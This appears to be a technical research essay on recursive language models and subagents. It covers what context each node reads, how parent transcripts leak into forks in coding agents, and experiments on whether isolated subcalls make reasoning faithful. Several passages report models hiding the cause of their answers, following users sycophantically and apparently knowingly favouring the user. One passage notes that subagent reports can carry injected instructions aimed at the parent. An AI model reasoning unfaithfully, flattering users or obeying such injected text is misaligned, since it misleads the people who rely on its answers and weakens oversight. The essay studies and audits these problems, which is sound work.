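The proof simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The machine has a tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and an internal state. An ordinary simulation would keep a record of the whole tape. The recursive model instead asks for single facts, such as which symbol is in cell *p* after *t* steps. The node that receives this question works as follows:

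- If *t* is 0, it reads the symbol from the input.
- Otherwise, it asks a child where the head was one step earlier.
- If the head was at a different cell, then cell *p* has not changed, so the node asks what it contained after *t* − 1 steps and returns that.
- If the head was at *p*, the node asks for the machine's state and the symbol under the head at that time, looks up the machine's rule, and returns the symbol that the rule writes.

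Similar procedures find the state and the position of the head. Each node makes a few subcalls and gets a short answer from each, so its context holds little more than the input and the numbers *t* and *p*. If the machine runs for *T* steps, each number takes about log₂ *T* binary digits, and the whole context takes *n* + O(log *T*) tokens. For an input of 1,000 tokens and a computation of 2²⁰ steps (just over a million), each number has about 20 binary digits. A chain of thought that wrote one token per step would need more than a million tokens.

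The theorem doesn't help when the input itself is long. Every node in the construction receives the complete input as part of its subquestion, so *S* must be at least *n*. Yang and colleagues state that recursion cannot make the active context shorter than the input a call has to read. In their example of finding a fact hidden in a long document, the hard part is getting access to the text, and recursion helps only when the relevant passage is already in the context or the model has some other way to fetch it.

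So the construction satisfies the isolation premise while giving every node the whole problem. It can still support insufficiency, because of how much work the problem takes. Yang and colleagues also show that a single context of length *S*, with no subcalls, can solve only problems that take at most about *S*² steps. Complexity theory proves that some problems need exponentially many. For those problems, no node could do the whole computation in its own context, even with all of the input in front of it. (This is a statement about a problem across all its inputs. A node might still guess the answer in a particular case.)

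The stack may also become as deep as the computation is long, because each question about step *t* leads to questions about step *t* − 1. In the example, a million suspended texts, each with a 1,000-token input, contain more than a billion tokens in total. The simulation also repeats calls. The paper's bound on the number of calls grows like 4^*t*, which exceeds a million at *t* = 10. Memoization would avoid most of this repetition.

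Yang and colleagues prove that recursion loses this advantage if its depth has a fixed limit, because it can then solve no more than a program with a single context that it periodically replaces with a summary. Most of the advantage that the theorem establishes therefore requires trees far deeper than the ones people run.

### What the nodes of a Recursive Language Model read

*Recursive Language Models*, by Zhang and colleagues, addresses the difficulty that the theorem does not resolve. Its program keeps a long input in a Python session, so no node has to read all of it. The latest version of the paper, from May 2026, tests up to three levels of recursion.

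The root starts with the question and a short description of the input. Each time it runs code, the program adds the code and a shortened version of the printed output to the root's context. If each turn adds *c* tokens and the context holds *K*, the root gets at most *K*/*c* turns. With *K* = 272,000 and *c* = 2,000, that is 136 turns. Each turn can still launch any number of subcalls, because the answers go into Python variables that the root doesn't have to read.

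The root has two kinds of subcall available when the program allows more than one level:

- A plain call sends the child a string that the root's code has put together. The child reads all of it and replies once.
- A full recursive call gives the child a text and a question, along with a Python session of its own. The child starts with only a description of the text, explores it with code, and can make further subcalls.

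Neither child receives the root's transcript, so both are isolated, but their contexts can differ in size. The child of a plain call reads every character that the root sends, while the child of a full call can access the whole text but may read very little of it. At the maximum depth, the program replaces a full call with a plain one, so the same line of code can produce a much larger context.

The root's instructions encourage large subcalls. They say a child can handle around 500,000 characters, suggest giving it ten documents at a time, and advise the root to check whether the input fits into a few calls. One of the sample programs pastes the original query and a tenth of the documents into each child's prompt.

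At four characters per token, 500,000 characters are about 125,000 tokens, or more than 80,000 words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need over five hours to check one node's input.

### What remains when one subcall is that large

The child still gets only a string, so the isolation premise still holds. Whether the size premise still holds depends on the task. The table gives the scores with GPT-5 at the root and GPT-5-mini in the subcalls. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except in the last row, which uses a measure that penalises both missed pairs and wrongly listed ones.

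| Task | Input in tokens | GPT-5 with the input in its context | Root and Python, no subcalls | Plain subcalls | Up to three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a code repository | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 |
| Research questions over 1,000 documents | 6 to 11 million | 0.0 (too long) | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| Counting categories in a long list | 131,000 | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
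| Listing pairs of entries | 32,000 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

The document collections are far too long for any node, so they easily satisfy the size premise. Yet the root scores 88.0 without children, and subcalls add only about three points. Most of these questions don't need a tree, because the answer depends on a few documents that the root can find with a keyword search.

The pairs task has the shortest input. One such input is 76,803 characters long, and a single subcall has a stated capacity of about six times that, so the input is not too large for one node. But GPT-5 almost completely fails when it reads the whole list at once, and each extra level of recursion raises the score. These results are the best evidence in the table that many nodes were needed, even though one node could have read the whole input.

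A second level of recursion doesn't help every model. With Qwen3-Coder in place of GPT-5, the score on the counting task fell from 48.0 with plain subcalls to 26.0 with two levels. Zhang and colleagues attribute such declines to coding errors, which are more common when the subcalls write code too. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), an independent reproduction, also found that a second level lowered accuracy. Some runs took over 700 seconds on a single query because the model kept making new calls to verify answers it had already extracted. In one failure, the program produced the "magic numbers" of nuclear physics, which the model knew from training, instead of searching its input.

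That failure suggests that the size premise overlooks information the model learned in training, which a node can use however little it reads. In one successful run on the document collection, the root had to identify the winner of a beauty pageant at an unnamed town's festival for a fish and vegetable stew. Its first search, before it had read any document, included "Agoo" and "Dinengdeng Festival". The model had apparently identified the town and the stew from the question.

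Insufficiency clearly fails in the rest of that run. The root's search found an article among the 1,000 documents, and the root sent it to a child, which returned the winner, Maria Dalmacio. Two further subcalls confirmed the details and shortened the name. No node read more than a small fraction of the collection's 8.3 million tokens, but the child had the final answer after reading one article.

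### The single-node check

These cases suggest a direct test of the insufficiency premise. A tester takes a node from a finished run, leaves its context unchanged except for adding the root's question, and asks it for the final answer without further subcalls. If the node can answer, its context was sufficient for the root's question. The substitution test described earlier instead checks whether extra context changes a child's answer to its own subquestion.

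To test a node that made subcalls, the tester has to cut off the node's context before the first subcall's answer came back. Otherwise the root would always pass, since it has just read everything the tree produced. Zhang and colleagues' runs without subcalls are close to this test for the root, because they use the same model, question and Python session but no children. By this measure, the root alone is nearly sufficient for the document collection but far from sufficient for the pairs task.

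The child that read the article about the festival would pass, because it gave the final answer during the run. The children in one of the pairs runs would fail, and no experiment is needed to show this. Qwen3-Coder split the input list into batches of 100 lines, so no child saw more than 100 users. By the run's own count, 131 users qualified, which makes 8,515 pairs. No child had enough names to write out all the pairs, however capable it was.

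The check needs a control, in which the same model gets the original question with no other context. In the multiplication example, the question contains the whole problem, so any node that receives it will pass, even if the node's context is irrelevant. The control would pass too, which shows that the task was small enough for one node from the start. The control also detects answers the model remembers from training. A node's context explains its success only if the node does better than the control.

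The larger the tree, the more likely it is that some node will answer correctly by chance. If eight nodes each guess the answer to a yes-or-no question, at least one will be right 99.6% of the time. The tester should therefore choose the node in advance, for example the one with the largest context, and compare its accuracy with the whole tree's over many questions. The result also depends on which model answers. The children used GPT-5-mini, and GPT-5's scores in the table do not show what GPT-5-mini could have done with the same text.

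Adding the original question makes the check deliberately strict, because many isolated children never receive that question. A child that passes had the material for the final answer but may not have known what the material was for. Failure is harder to interpret, because a node that fails with one set of tools might succeed with another. GPT-5, for example, did far better on the pairs task when the list was in a Python session than when it was in the model's context. A fair check therefore gives the node every tool it had in the original run.

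The result can differ even within one benchmark. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini, a set of long problems made of interdependent steps. They gave the root hints to have one child read the whole problem and list its steps without solving them. The root was then to send each step to another child as a self-contained question, with the earlier results it needed but without the overall problem. With these hints, the tree solved 65.6% of the problems. A single context with the whole problem and similar hints, but no Python session or subcalls, solved 28.6%. On the mathematics problems, however, the single context solved 37.0% and the tree 32.0%, so the tree's success there doesn't show that the work needed more than one node.

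## How a parent's context reaches a subcall

Whether a node could have answered the root's question alone depends largely on what the program put in its context. Suppose a root node must advise a manufacturer whether to recall a kettle. Its transcript contains that question, an earlier child's report that three customers suffered burns, and a draft sentence in favour of a recall. The root then sends a new child the question "How many of these 40 complaints mention a hot handle?", with the complaints pasted in. The table orders four designs by how much that child would usually read.

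| What the child reads | What it can infer about the root question |
|---|---|
| Only the subquestion | Somebody is interested in hot handles, perhaps for safety reasons |
| The subquestion and the root's prompt | The count bears on a recall |
| The subquestion and selected context, such as the report of burns | Hot handles may have injured people, but the decision at stake is unclear |
| The subquestion and the full transcript | The decision, the evidence so far and the conclusion the root favours |

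### From one subquestion to the whole transcript

Even an isolated child can infer something about its parent's context from the subquestion. To reveal less, the parent has to request more information than it needs. For example, the root could have the child sort all 40 complaints by topic and then select the ones about hot handles from the child's answer, but the root would have a longer answer to process.

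The second design is the variant that Yang and colleagues call prompt prefixing. A child whose own text is *s* receives *x*₀ ∥ *s*, the root's prompt *x*₀ followed by *s*. At any depth, the child's context includes the purpose of the whole tree, but not the reason for its parent's call or the results its grandparent had obtained.

The prefix counts towards the active context but doesn't grow with depth. With a 1,000-token prompt, the isolated nodes in the earlier size example would read 6,300 tokens instead of 5,300 at every depth.

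Whether selected context is part of the subquestion or leakage depends on who selects it. *Harness as a Language* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes JAZ, a framework in which a model writes Python code and starts subagents by calling a function named invoke. In the paper's example, an agent that has to plot a dataset first searches the web for advice, then starts one child per plot and gives each child the data and the search output. The search output is the only entry from the parent's history that the children receive. It is part of the subquestion because the parent chose to include it in the call. If the surrounding program had automatically attached the parent's last three turns, the same text would be leakage, because the parent would not have chosen it for that child.

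Two early experiments used designs from the middle of the scale. In 2018, Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei trained a model on algorithmic tasks, such as finding shortest paths in a graph, by splitting each question into easier ones for the model to answer. With each subquestion, the model could also read the facts of the problem, such as the list of edges. This resembles prompt prefixing, except that the shared text held the data and not the original question. In 2021, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI had a model summarise sections of a book and then summarise the summaries. They also gave the model selected context, using a fixed rule that supplied its summaries of earlier passages so that each new summary would follow on from the one before.

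### Forks and fresh subagents in Claude Code

According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, as of November 2026, an ordinary subagent starts with a fresh context that excludes even the files the parent has already read. A fork inherits the parent's conversation, system prompt, tools and model.

Users can start a fork, and Claude can also start one without being asked when fork mode is on. Fork mode has been on by default in terminal sessions since version 2.1.232 and in other sessions since version 2.1.302. A user who asks for "a subagent" may therefore get either a fork or an ordinary subagent. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, warns about subagents that inherit the conversation they were supposed to audit.

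The names of the settings can be misleading. A subagent with "isolation: worktree" gets its own copy of the project's files, but the setting doesn't isolate its context, so a fork can use this setting and still read the whole conversation. A skill (a reusable set of instructions) with "context: fork" runs in a subagent that, unlike a fork, starts without the conversation history. An auditor should therefore check what a subagent received rather than rely on its configuration labels. Claude Code keeps each subagent's transcript in a separate file, which it deletes after 30 days by default.

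By default, subagents can start further subagents, up to three layers below the main conversation, but a fork cannot start another fork. Claude Code therefore doesn't produce the long chains of forks in the earlier size example.

### Copied history in Codex

OpenAI offers developers a similar feature in beta through its API, for models up to GPT-6.2 Astra. Every root agent automatically receives an instruction that includes the sentence "You can decide how much context you want to propagate". The agent sets this amount with the fork_turns parameter each time it starts a subagent.

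The parent model chooses how much of its context each child inherits, so one tree can contain both isolated children and children that read everything. A programmer can establish isolation in a fixed call-and-return program by reading the code, but here someone has to check the parameter on every call or change the program to allow only one value.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a parameter with the same name. According to Trellis, which makes an add-on for coding agents, the parameter's default value is "all", which copies the parent's transcript. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, a user complains that no setting changes this default. The user's workaround is a standing instruction to choose "none", or to pass a few turns if the child needs specific recent decisions. OpenAI's page on Codex subagents says that children inherit the parent's model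 and permissions, but doesn't mention the transcript.

Trellis found that a copied transcript could make a child wait for itself. Its standing instructions told agents to wait for any subagents they had started, and a child that inherited its parent's transcript could mistake the parent's records of starting subagents for its own. In the example Trellis gives, the limit on the wait was 480,000 milliseconds, or eight minutes. Trellis now tells agents to set fork_turns to "none". This is an anecdote from one tool maker, but the cause is unusually clear, since a child without the transcript would have had no such records to misread.

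Codex developer jif-oai explains in the notes to *Add MultiAgentV2 root and subagent context hints* that a forked subagent could inherit guidance intended for its parent, which might be out of date or conflict with the subagent's own. The code change gives roots and subagents separate guidance.

OpenAI's sample log shows the fork_turns parameter in plain text, as "all", but shows the message to the subagent only in encrypted form. A developer can see that the child inherited the whole conversation, but can't read the subquestion. If fork_turns were "none", the encrypted message would be the only text the parent had written for the child.

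### Why a shared cache makes inheritance cheap

Copying a long transcript into every child takes less computation than one might expect. For each token, the model computes sets of numbers called keys and values, which it uses when processing later tokens. In the models behind these products, a token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two requests begin with exactly the same text, the server can therefore compute the keys and values for that part once, store them in a KV cache, and use them for both requests.

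A fork begins with its parent's exact text, so its first request can use the parent's cache. The coding tool Qwen Code also relies on this, according to Qwen's *Fork Subagent Design*. Its parallel forks start with an identical copy of the parent's conversation and differ only at the end, where each receives its own task.

*How Forked Sub-Agents Share Prompt Cache for 90% Savings*, a blog post by finisky, gives the example of a parent with 100,000 tokens of context that starts three children, each needing all of it. The program sends 300,000 tokens, but the post puts Anthropic's discount on cached text at 90%, so they cost as much as 30,000 tokens at full price. At that discount, a fresh subagent that had to read more than 10,000 tokens of files to catch up would cost more for that reading than a fork would for its inherited 100,000 tokens.

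The discount also discourages selecting context, because it applies only to text that matches from the very beginning. An excerpt from the middle of the transcript, or a new summary, is billed at full price. A 20,000-token excerpt would cost twice as much as the complete 100,000-token transcript at the discounted price, so a developer considering only input cost would pass everything.

The saving depends on whether the server still has the stored results, which take up a lot of memory. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Capture the lifecycle* that a context of 258,000 tokens needs 93 gigabytes with the model GLM-4.7, or about 360 kilobytes per token. When they replayed three agent workloads on a cluster of servers, two existing cache managers achieved average hit rates of 28.1% and 39.8%, although 82.8% was possible in theory. One reason for the low rates is that an agent's context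 often sits idle while the agent waits for a tool or a subagent, and the server discards it to make room.

Sharing a cache does not by itself leak context between subcalls, because the server reuses stored results only for text already in the child's input. Two fresh subagents can therefore share a cached system prompt without either receiving the other's context. A cache miss makes a fork slower and more expensive but does not change the transcript it receives.

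### Variables, files and memory

Some context reaches a child without appearing in its first input. In JAZ, everything a model has seen, including the history of its own session, is also a variable in its Python environment. A model whose context is nearly full can hand the remaining work to a new subagent and include `prev_history=__history__` in the call, which gives the subagent access to the entire history. JAZ shows the subagent the beginning of each variable, up to 50,000 characters by default, and the subagent can use code to read further.

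Such a reference complicates the substitution test, because the result depends on whether the tester counts the history it points to as part of the subquestion. If so, the history stays fixed and the child passes. Otherwise the tester replaces the history while keeping the text of the call fixed, and the child's answer may well change. Counting the history fits the definition better, because the parent deliberately passed it on, but it makes the subquestion as long as the history. A log of only the call's text would then make the subquestion look much shorter than it is, so the log should also store the contents of each variable passed to a child and the output of any code the child uses to read them.

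JAZ also has scoped variables, which every subagent below a certain point receives automatically. Li and colleagues use them mainly for tools that all subagents should have, such as a web search function. A tool that the programmer sets up before the run isn't leakage, since it doesn't vary with the parent's context. But if a parent stored its draft conclusion in a scoped variable, that would be leakage, because every descendant could read it even though no subquestion mentioned it. A tester could find this by listing the variables available to each child and excluding those passed in the call.

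Files are a more common route. A Claude Code subagent starts in the main conversation's working directory, so it can open notes that the parent saved there. If the subquestion includes the instruction "read notes.txt", the file works like a reference and its contents count as part of the message. If the child finds the notes without being pointed to them, they are leakage. An auditor can find such cases by checking, for each file the child opened, who last changed it and whether the subquestion named it.

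A child may receive some of its parent's context without opening a file. Most Claude Code subagents start with a snapshot of the project's status in Git, the system programmers use to track changes. The snapshot can show the current branch's name and recent changes. If the parent had named its branch "fix-overheating-handle", the child would see the parent's conclusion before reading any complaints.

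A subagent can also have a memory directory that persists between conversations. At the start of each run, Claude Code loads up to the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the subagent's main memory file, so material from one run can reach a later run whose parent has never seen it. This is leakage if the material came from the current parent's context. Otherwise the material came from an unrelated job, which is a different failure of isolation, and a substitution test that changes only the parent's context will miss it. Saving a copy of the memory file at the start of every run would expose both kinds of failure.

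### Standing instructions and lists of agents

Many programs load the same instructions into every node. Claude Code reads them from files called CLAUDE.md, which can contain, for example, coding conventions or a description of the project. Most subagents receive the same files as the main conversation, but two built-in ones, Explore and Plan, start without them. Developers can also switch off most of these files for their own subagents.

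These files aren't leakage if nobody edits them during the run, because although both parent and child read them, a change in the parent's notes doesn't change the files. They can still reveal the tree's purpose to a child. A line such as "This project assesses whether to recall the kettle" would put every node on the second row of the table, as if the program used prompt prefixing. If the parent edits a file and a later child loads the new version, the edit is leakage. An auditor can check for this by comparing the instructions each child received with the version from before the run.

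Programs for teams of agents also give each agent some information about the other nodes. In OpenAI's system, each subagent has a path such as /root/reviewer/tester, built from names its ancestors chose. A path like /root/justify\_recall/count\_complaints would reveal that the count is meant to justify a recall. Agents can also call a function that lists every agent in the tree with the last task message it received, so a child can read its siblings' subquestions. Calls to this function appear in the log, so an auditor can at least tell which children used it.

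### Leading subquestions and returned answers

The root's query to the child could have been "How many of these 40 complaints confirm that the handle overheats?" The word "confirm" suggests the root's conclusion, and a child biased toward helpfulness may count doubtful cases. The substitution test can't detect this problem because the wording is part of a legitimate message, not leakage.

To check whether subquestions reveal the parent's expected answers, a tester can give a separate model only the subquestion and have it guess the expected answer. If the guesses are right more often than chance over many subcalls, the subquestions are revealing that information. To find out whether the wording affects the child's answer, the tester can rerun each child with a neutral question, then with one that suggests a different answer, and compare the results.

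A parent can bias a subcall through the evidence it selects, even if it words the subquestion neutrally. If the company has received 400 complaints and the root sends only the 40 that sound most dangerous, the subquestion's wording won't reveal the selection. To detect it, the auditor has to compare the material the root sent with the material it had.

One child's answer can also reach another child. Suppose the first child reports that all three burns came from the handle. If the root includes this answer in its next subquestion, it is a message, and Claude Code's documentation recommends this pattern for work that proceeds in stages. If the second child is a fork, it reads the answer in the inherited transcript, which is leakage even if the subquestion doesn't refer to it. To tell these cases apart, an auditor can search the second child's input for distinctive phrases from the first child's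 answer and note where they occur. The search will miss paraphrases, but a rerun with a different first answer and the same second subquestion would catch leakage in any wording, provided it affects the result.

Both companies' products also let a parent send a new task to a child that has already finished one. In Claude Code, the resumed child keeps its full history, including its earlier reasoning and tool results, so its second answer depends on that history as well as the second message. A log should record the complete sequence of messages as the subquestion, and a program that caches answers should not store the second answer under the second message alone.

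### Shared weights

The parent and child are often calls to the same model, with the same weights. If the model has learned, incorrectly, that kettle handles never exceed a certain temperature, both calls may make the same mistake even if no text passes between them. The weights are then a common cause of both answers, but they aren't a route for leakage, because changing the parent's context doesn't change the weights.

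If a parent and child make the same mistake, the log can look just as it would if the parent's context had leaked. The substitution test distinguishes the two cases by giving the parent an unrelated problem. If the child still makes the mistake, the parent's context did not cause it. The one exception is a program that trains the model on its own transcripts while the tree is still running, because a parent's notes could then change the weights and affect a later child that never reads them.

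### Downward and upward isolation

Claude Code's fresh subagents and forks both keep their intermediate work out of the parent's context. This upward isolation is independent of downward isolation, which limits what the child reads.

| | The parent receives only the result | The parent also receives the working |
|---|---|---|
| The child reads only what the parent wrote for it | Yang and colleagues' recursive model | A program that appends an isolated child's whole transcript to the parent's |
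| The child reads the parent's context | A fork | An ordinary chain of thought |

Context-Folding, a method published in 2025 for agents that work on long tasks, is a form of fork. When the agent starts a branch, its earlier history stays in its context. When the branch ends, the program removes the branch's steps from the agent's context and keeps a short summary.

Upward isolation makes the parent's context smaller but not the child's. Suppose a root with 20,000 tokens of context starts three forks at once, and each writes 5,000 tokens and returns a 200-token result. The root ends with 20,600 tokens, compared with 35,000 if it had done all the work in one context. But each fork starts with a copy of the root's 20,000 tokens, so its context grows to 25,000. The largest context is therefore 25,000 tokens instead of 35,000.

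Information also leaks from a subagent to its parent. A subagent's changes to shared files remain after it finishes, and the parent may read them later even if the final report doesn't mention them. The report can also contain text from a web page or file that the subagent read, including instructions aimed at the parent. Claude Code scans each report for text that imitates its own system messages or mentions permission settings. It adds a warning if it finds any, but doesn't determine whether the text is malicious.

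## Whether isolated subanswers really determine the final answer

Isolating subcalls makes no difference to the final answer if the root call doesn't use their answers. The root can often answer without them because its context includes the original question. Showing that the subanswers influenced the result therefore takes separate evidence, even when the subcalls are isolated. The main early evidence comes from *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), which compared two programs that split questions into subquestions. One answered all the subquestions in a single shared context, and the other answered each in its own context.

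The researchers wanted to elicit faithful reasoning, which is written reasoning that reflects what actually determined the model's answer. A chain of thought is unfaithful if its steps are sensible but the answer doesn't depend on them, or if its steps support an answer that was determined by something they omit.

### The two kinds of decomposition

The model had the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3, with further training on human feedback to make it helpful. It answered 1,200 multiple-choice questions, 300 from each of four tests. HotpotQA and StrategyQA contain questions that take several steps to answer, such as whether two bands have the same number of members. OpenBookQA covers elementary science, and TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions.

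In the shared-context method, the model writes a subquestion, answers it immediately, and continues in the same text until it has what it needs. The isolated method, which the paper calls factored decomposition, has three stages:

1. Decomposition: the root reads the question and the answer options and lists subquestions, some with placeholders for answers it doesn't have yet.
2. Subquestion answering: the program sends each subquestion that has no placeholder to the model in a fresh context. The root receives the answers, fills in the placeholders and revises its list, and the cycle repeats until the root signals that it is done.
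3. Recomposition: the program puts the original question, the options and all the subquestions with their answers into a new prompt, and the model picks an option.

The question in one worked example is about the maiden name of the wife of the NBA's all-time leading scorer. The root's first subquestion is who holds the scoring record. The answer, "LeBron James", goes into the next subquestion, "Who is the wife of LeBron James?", and the answer to that goes into a subquestion about Savannah James's maiden name. The child that answers "Brinson" receives no information about basketball beyond what it can infer from the name.

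In another worked example, the question is whether Michael Jackson was born in the United States, and the root passes the entire question to a child. The child is isolated, but it answers the question by itself.

### Four measures

Accuracy is the percentage of questions for which the model picked the correct option.

The truncation test measures how much of the written reasoning the model's final answer depends on. The researchers removed all of the reasoning, put it back one step at a time, and asked for a final answer at each point. They plotted how often this answer matched the one the model gave with the full reasoning. The score is the area between that curve and a line at 100%, or roughly the average shortfall in percentage points. For example, if the answers match 80% of the time with no reasoning, 90% with half of it and 100% with all of it, the score is 10. A higher score means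 the final answer depended on more of the reasoning.

In the planted-mistake test, the same model, working in a separate context, rewrites one step to make it wrong. In the two decomposition methods, a step is a subquestion with its answer, and the model changes only that answer. The method then continues from the altered step, so later steps may build on the mistake or repair it. The researchers did this at three random steps in each piece of reasoning and counted how often the final answer changed.

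In the suggested-answer test, the user says they think a particular wrong option is correct but are curious to hear the model's view. The test measures how many percentage points of accuracy the model loses. In the samples of reasoning that the researchers checked, the model never mentioned the suggestion, so when it followed the user, the written reasoning left out the cause.

The last two columns of the table separately show the effect of the question-and-answer format (shared decomposition minus chain of thought) and the effect of isolation (isolated decomposition minus shared decomposition).

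| Measure | Chain of thought | Shared decomposition | Isolated decomposition | Effect of format | Effect of isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 | −0.4 | −3.8 |
| Truncation score | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 | +0.9 | +8.8 |
| Answers changed by a planted mistake (%) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 | +19.1 | +4.9 |
| Accuracy lost to a wrong suggestion (points) | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 | +7.8 | −19.9 |

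### What the format does and what isolation does

About four fifths of the gain on planted mistakes comes from the format of subquestions and short answers. A model writing a chain of thought can ignore a planted error. In one sample, the planted step was that seeing a full moon turns people into werewolves, but the model then wrote that nothing special happens and kept its original answer. The subquestion format makes this harder because the next subquestion often contains the previous answer.

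Some of this difference may come from how the chains of thought end. In the prompt's examples, they finish with a line such as "So the answer is C: Brinson", which the decompositions lack. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) corrupted the last third of worked arithmetic solutions that ended with an explicit answer, and the accuracy of a small model reading them fell by 76 percentage points. Deleting only the answer line reduced the drop to 4 points. If the 2023 model also tended to copy the last line, a chain of thought that repaired its planted mistake and ended with the right letter would have protected the final answer, whatever the earlier steps contained. The tendency nearly disappeared in the largest model Garcia tested (32 billion parameters), so it may not apply here. It also cannot explain the difference between the two decomposition methods, since neither uses an answer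 line.

Isolation accounts for nearly all of the gain on truncation. It accounts for more than all of the gain on suggested answers, because the format alone made the model more susceptible to the user's suggestion. A prompt with examples but no reasoning lost 16.6 points, less than either method that reasoned in one context. When the model answers subquestions with the suggestion in its context, it can lean towards the suggested option at every step. An isolated child cannot do this unless the root repeats the suggestion.

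Isolated decomposition has the lowest ordinary accuracy of the three methods, but the highest after subtracting the losses caused by a wrong suggestion. With a wrong suggestion, its accuracy is about 72.6%, compared with 64.7% for chain of thought and 56.5% for shared decomposition. The effect of isolation on accuracy therefore depends on what else is in the root's context. Without a suggestion, isolation lowers accuracy by between 2.0 points on TruthfulQA and 5.0 on StrategyQA, in part because the root sometimes writes subquestions that a child cannot answer without more context.

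A second bias test showed no clear benefit from isolation. The researchers rearranged the worked examples so that the correct option was always "A", then measured accuracy only on questions with a different correct option. Chain of thought lost 1.2 points and shared decomposition lost 2.8, while isolated decomposition gained 2.1, a gain the paper attributes to noise. The lack of a clear benefit is not very surprising, because a bias towards a letter is unlikely to distort the facts in a subanswer, whereas a bias towards a claim the user seems to favour might.

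### Other differences between the two programs

The two decomposition methods differ in more than the children's contexts. The most serious confound is the recomposition prompt, which tells the root that the subanswers were selected for their accuracy and that "you should defer to them on all matters". The shared method only asks for the most likely answer based on the text above. A root told to defer should change its answer more often when a subanswer is missing or wrong, and should give less weight to the user's suggestion. This could account for some of the effect in all three tests, and the experiment has no condition that would show how much.

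The subcalls can also reason before they answer. One of their worked examples takes several steps to count the primes below 5, but the program passes on only the result. The truncation test therefore cuts up a list of conclusions, each of which may rest on reasoning that is not in the list. Removing one conclusion may take away more than removing one sentence from a chain of thought.

The planted mistakes for isolated and shared decomposition came from different prompts. The isolated prompt contains an instruction to answer the subquestion incorrectly and three examples of wrong answers. In the shared prompt, one of the three examples leaves a correct list of primes below 10 unchanged, so some of the "mistakes" generated with that prompt may not have been mistakes. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference of 4.9 points across 1,200 questions, but a flawed example might produce one.

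A root can score well on these tests by following bad subanswers. The prompt with examples and no reasoning reached 79.7% accuracy. Chain of thought raised this by 6.3 points, while isolated decomposition raised it by only 2.1, although its truncation score was almost twice that of chain of thought. On OpenBookQA, isolated decomposition scored 85.7%, below the model's 88.0% without reasoning. Much of the extra influence of the isolated subanswers seems to have moved the root from right answers to wrong ones.

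These accuracies also limit how much the experiment can support the bounded-node claim. A single node that had read only the question and some examples was right about four times in five, so most of these questions didn't need a tree. The insufficiency premise requires that the root could not have chosen correctly without the subanswers, but the tests show only that the subanswers changed what it chose.

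The subanswers also did not fully determine the root's choice. Radhakrishnan and colleagues judged that over two thirds of the corrupted samples contained errors that should almost certainly have changed the final answer. They infer that their figures understate the model's sensitivity, since the remaining errors were harmless. But if the same proportion holds for isolated decomposition, where 33.6% of answers changed, then at least half of the errors that should have changed the answer did not.

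### The root as the remaining source of bias

A loss of 9.2 points remains even though no child reads the suggestion. The root still reads it, so the suggestion can affect the subquestions the root writes or the final option it chooses.

The root often works by elimination, writing subquestions about the options one at a time. For a question about a shoe that changes form at a certain temperature, the first subquestion was whether this could be described as the shoe's "melting range", the next was whether it could be described as its visual design, and so on. As with the kettle complaints, a root biased towards the user's option could skew the result by how it words the subquestions or which ones it leaves out.

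The root has to fill any gap the subanswers leave when it combines them. One TruthfulQA question asks when you should watch out for vampires. The isolated children answered that vampires do not exist, that they are active at night and that the phase of the moon affects them. A final child concluded "During a new moon", which was not among the options. The root then chose "in dark places", which no subanswer mentions, over the option that vampires aren't real. This example included no suggestion from a user, but one could easily influence the root's choice when the subanswers leave a gap like that.

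A tester could find out which stage matters more by showing the suggestion to the root only while it writes the subquestions, or only while it combines the answers. *CASE* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, uses a similar division for chains of thought. One of its measures changes the reasoning while keeping the question fixed, and another changes the question while keeping the reasoning fixed. If the answer changes in the second case, the question influences it directly, bypassing the written reasoning. Radhakrishnan and colleagues expected this influence to be small in isolated decomposition but did not measure it separately.

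Isolation can also reduce bias by losing information. In other tests, the user introduced themselves, described their views and then asked about philosophy, politics or language technology. A model that ignored the user's views should disagree with them half the time. The model disagreed in 14.7% of cases with isolated decomposition, 5.2% with shared decomposition and 4.7% with chain of thought. The researchers do not count this as a gain in faithfulness. The model reasoned openly about what the user would want to hear, and with isolated subcalls it probably just failed to write subquestions that would let it infer the user's views.

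A later experiment comes closer to testing isolation alone, because the child receives the whole question with only a few details removed. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) asked models for yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and gender. Including this information shifted GPT-4.1's log-odds of "yes" up or down by an average of 3.85, which multiplies or divides the odds by about 47.

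Telling GPT-4.1 to answer as if it didn't know the race and gender increased the average shift to 9.24. When the researchers added a version of the case without these details to the same conversation and told the model to consider only that version, the shift was still 7.25. When the model received an answer from a fresh copy that had read only the redacted case, its decisions moved closer to those of a truly blind model than under any other instruction, and the bias for or against particular groups was no longer statistically significant. The redacted text was available in both conditions, so the wording of the case cannot explain the difference. However, the root model also received the copy's finished answer, which it could simply repeat.

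The root was a source of bias in this experiment too. When GPT-4.1 wrote its own requests to the copy, it never stated the person's race or gender, but a third of the requests contained pronouns that revealed the person's gender when the instruction was to ignore it. In another test, the model had to take sides in 60 disputes between the user and somebody else, such as roommates who disagreed about the dishes. The researchers gave it the verdict of a copy that had read both accounts without knowing which was the user's. GPT-4.1 followed the verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% of the time when it did not.

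Christian and Mazor infer that the model was sometimes knowingly biased. The data don't show that the bias was knowing, but the root's only additional information was which side the user was on, so it is hard to defend the difference between its answer and the blind verdict as good judgement. The isolated call did make the problem visible, because an auditor with both the blind verdict and the final answer can find each case where they differ and check whether those cases tend to benefit the user.

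### Whether these tests measure faithfulness

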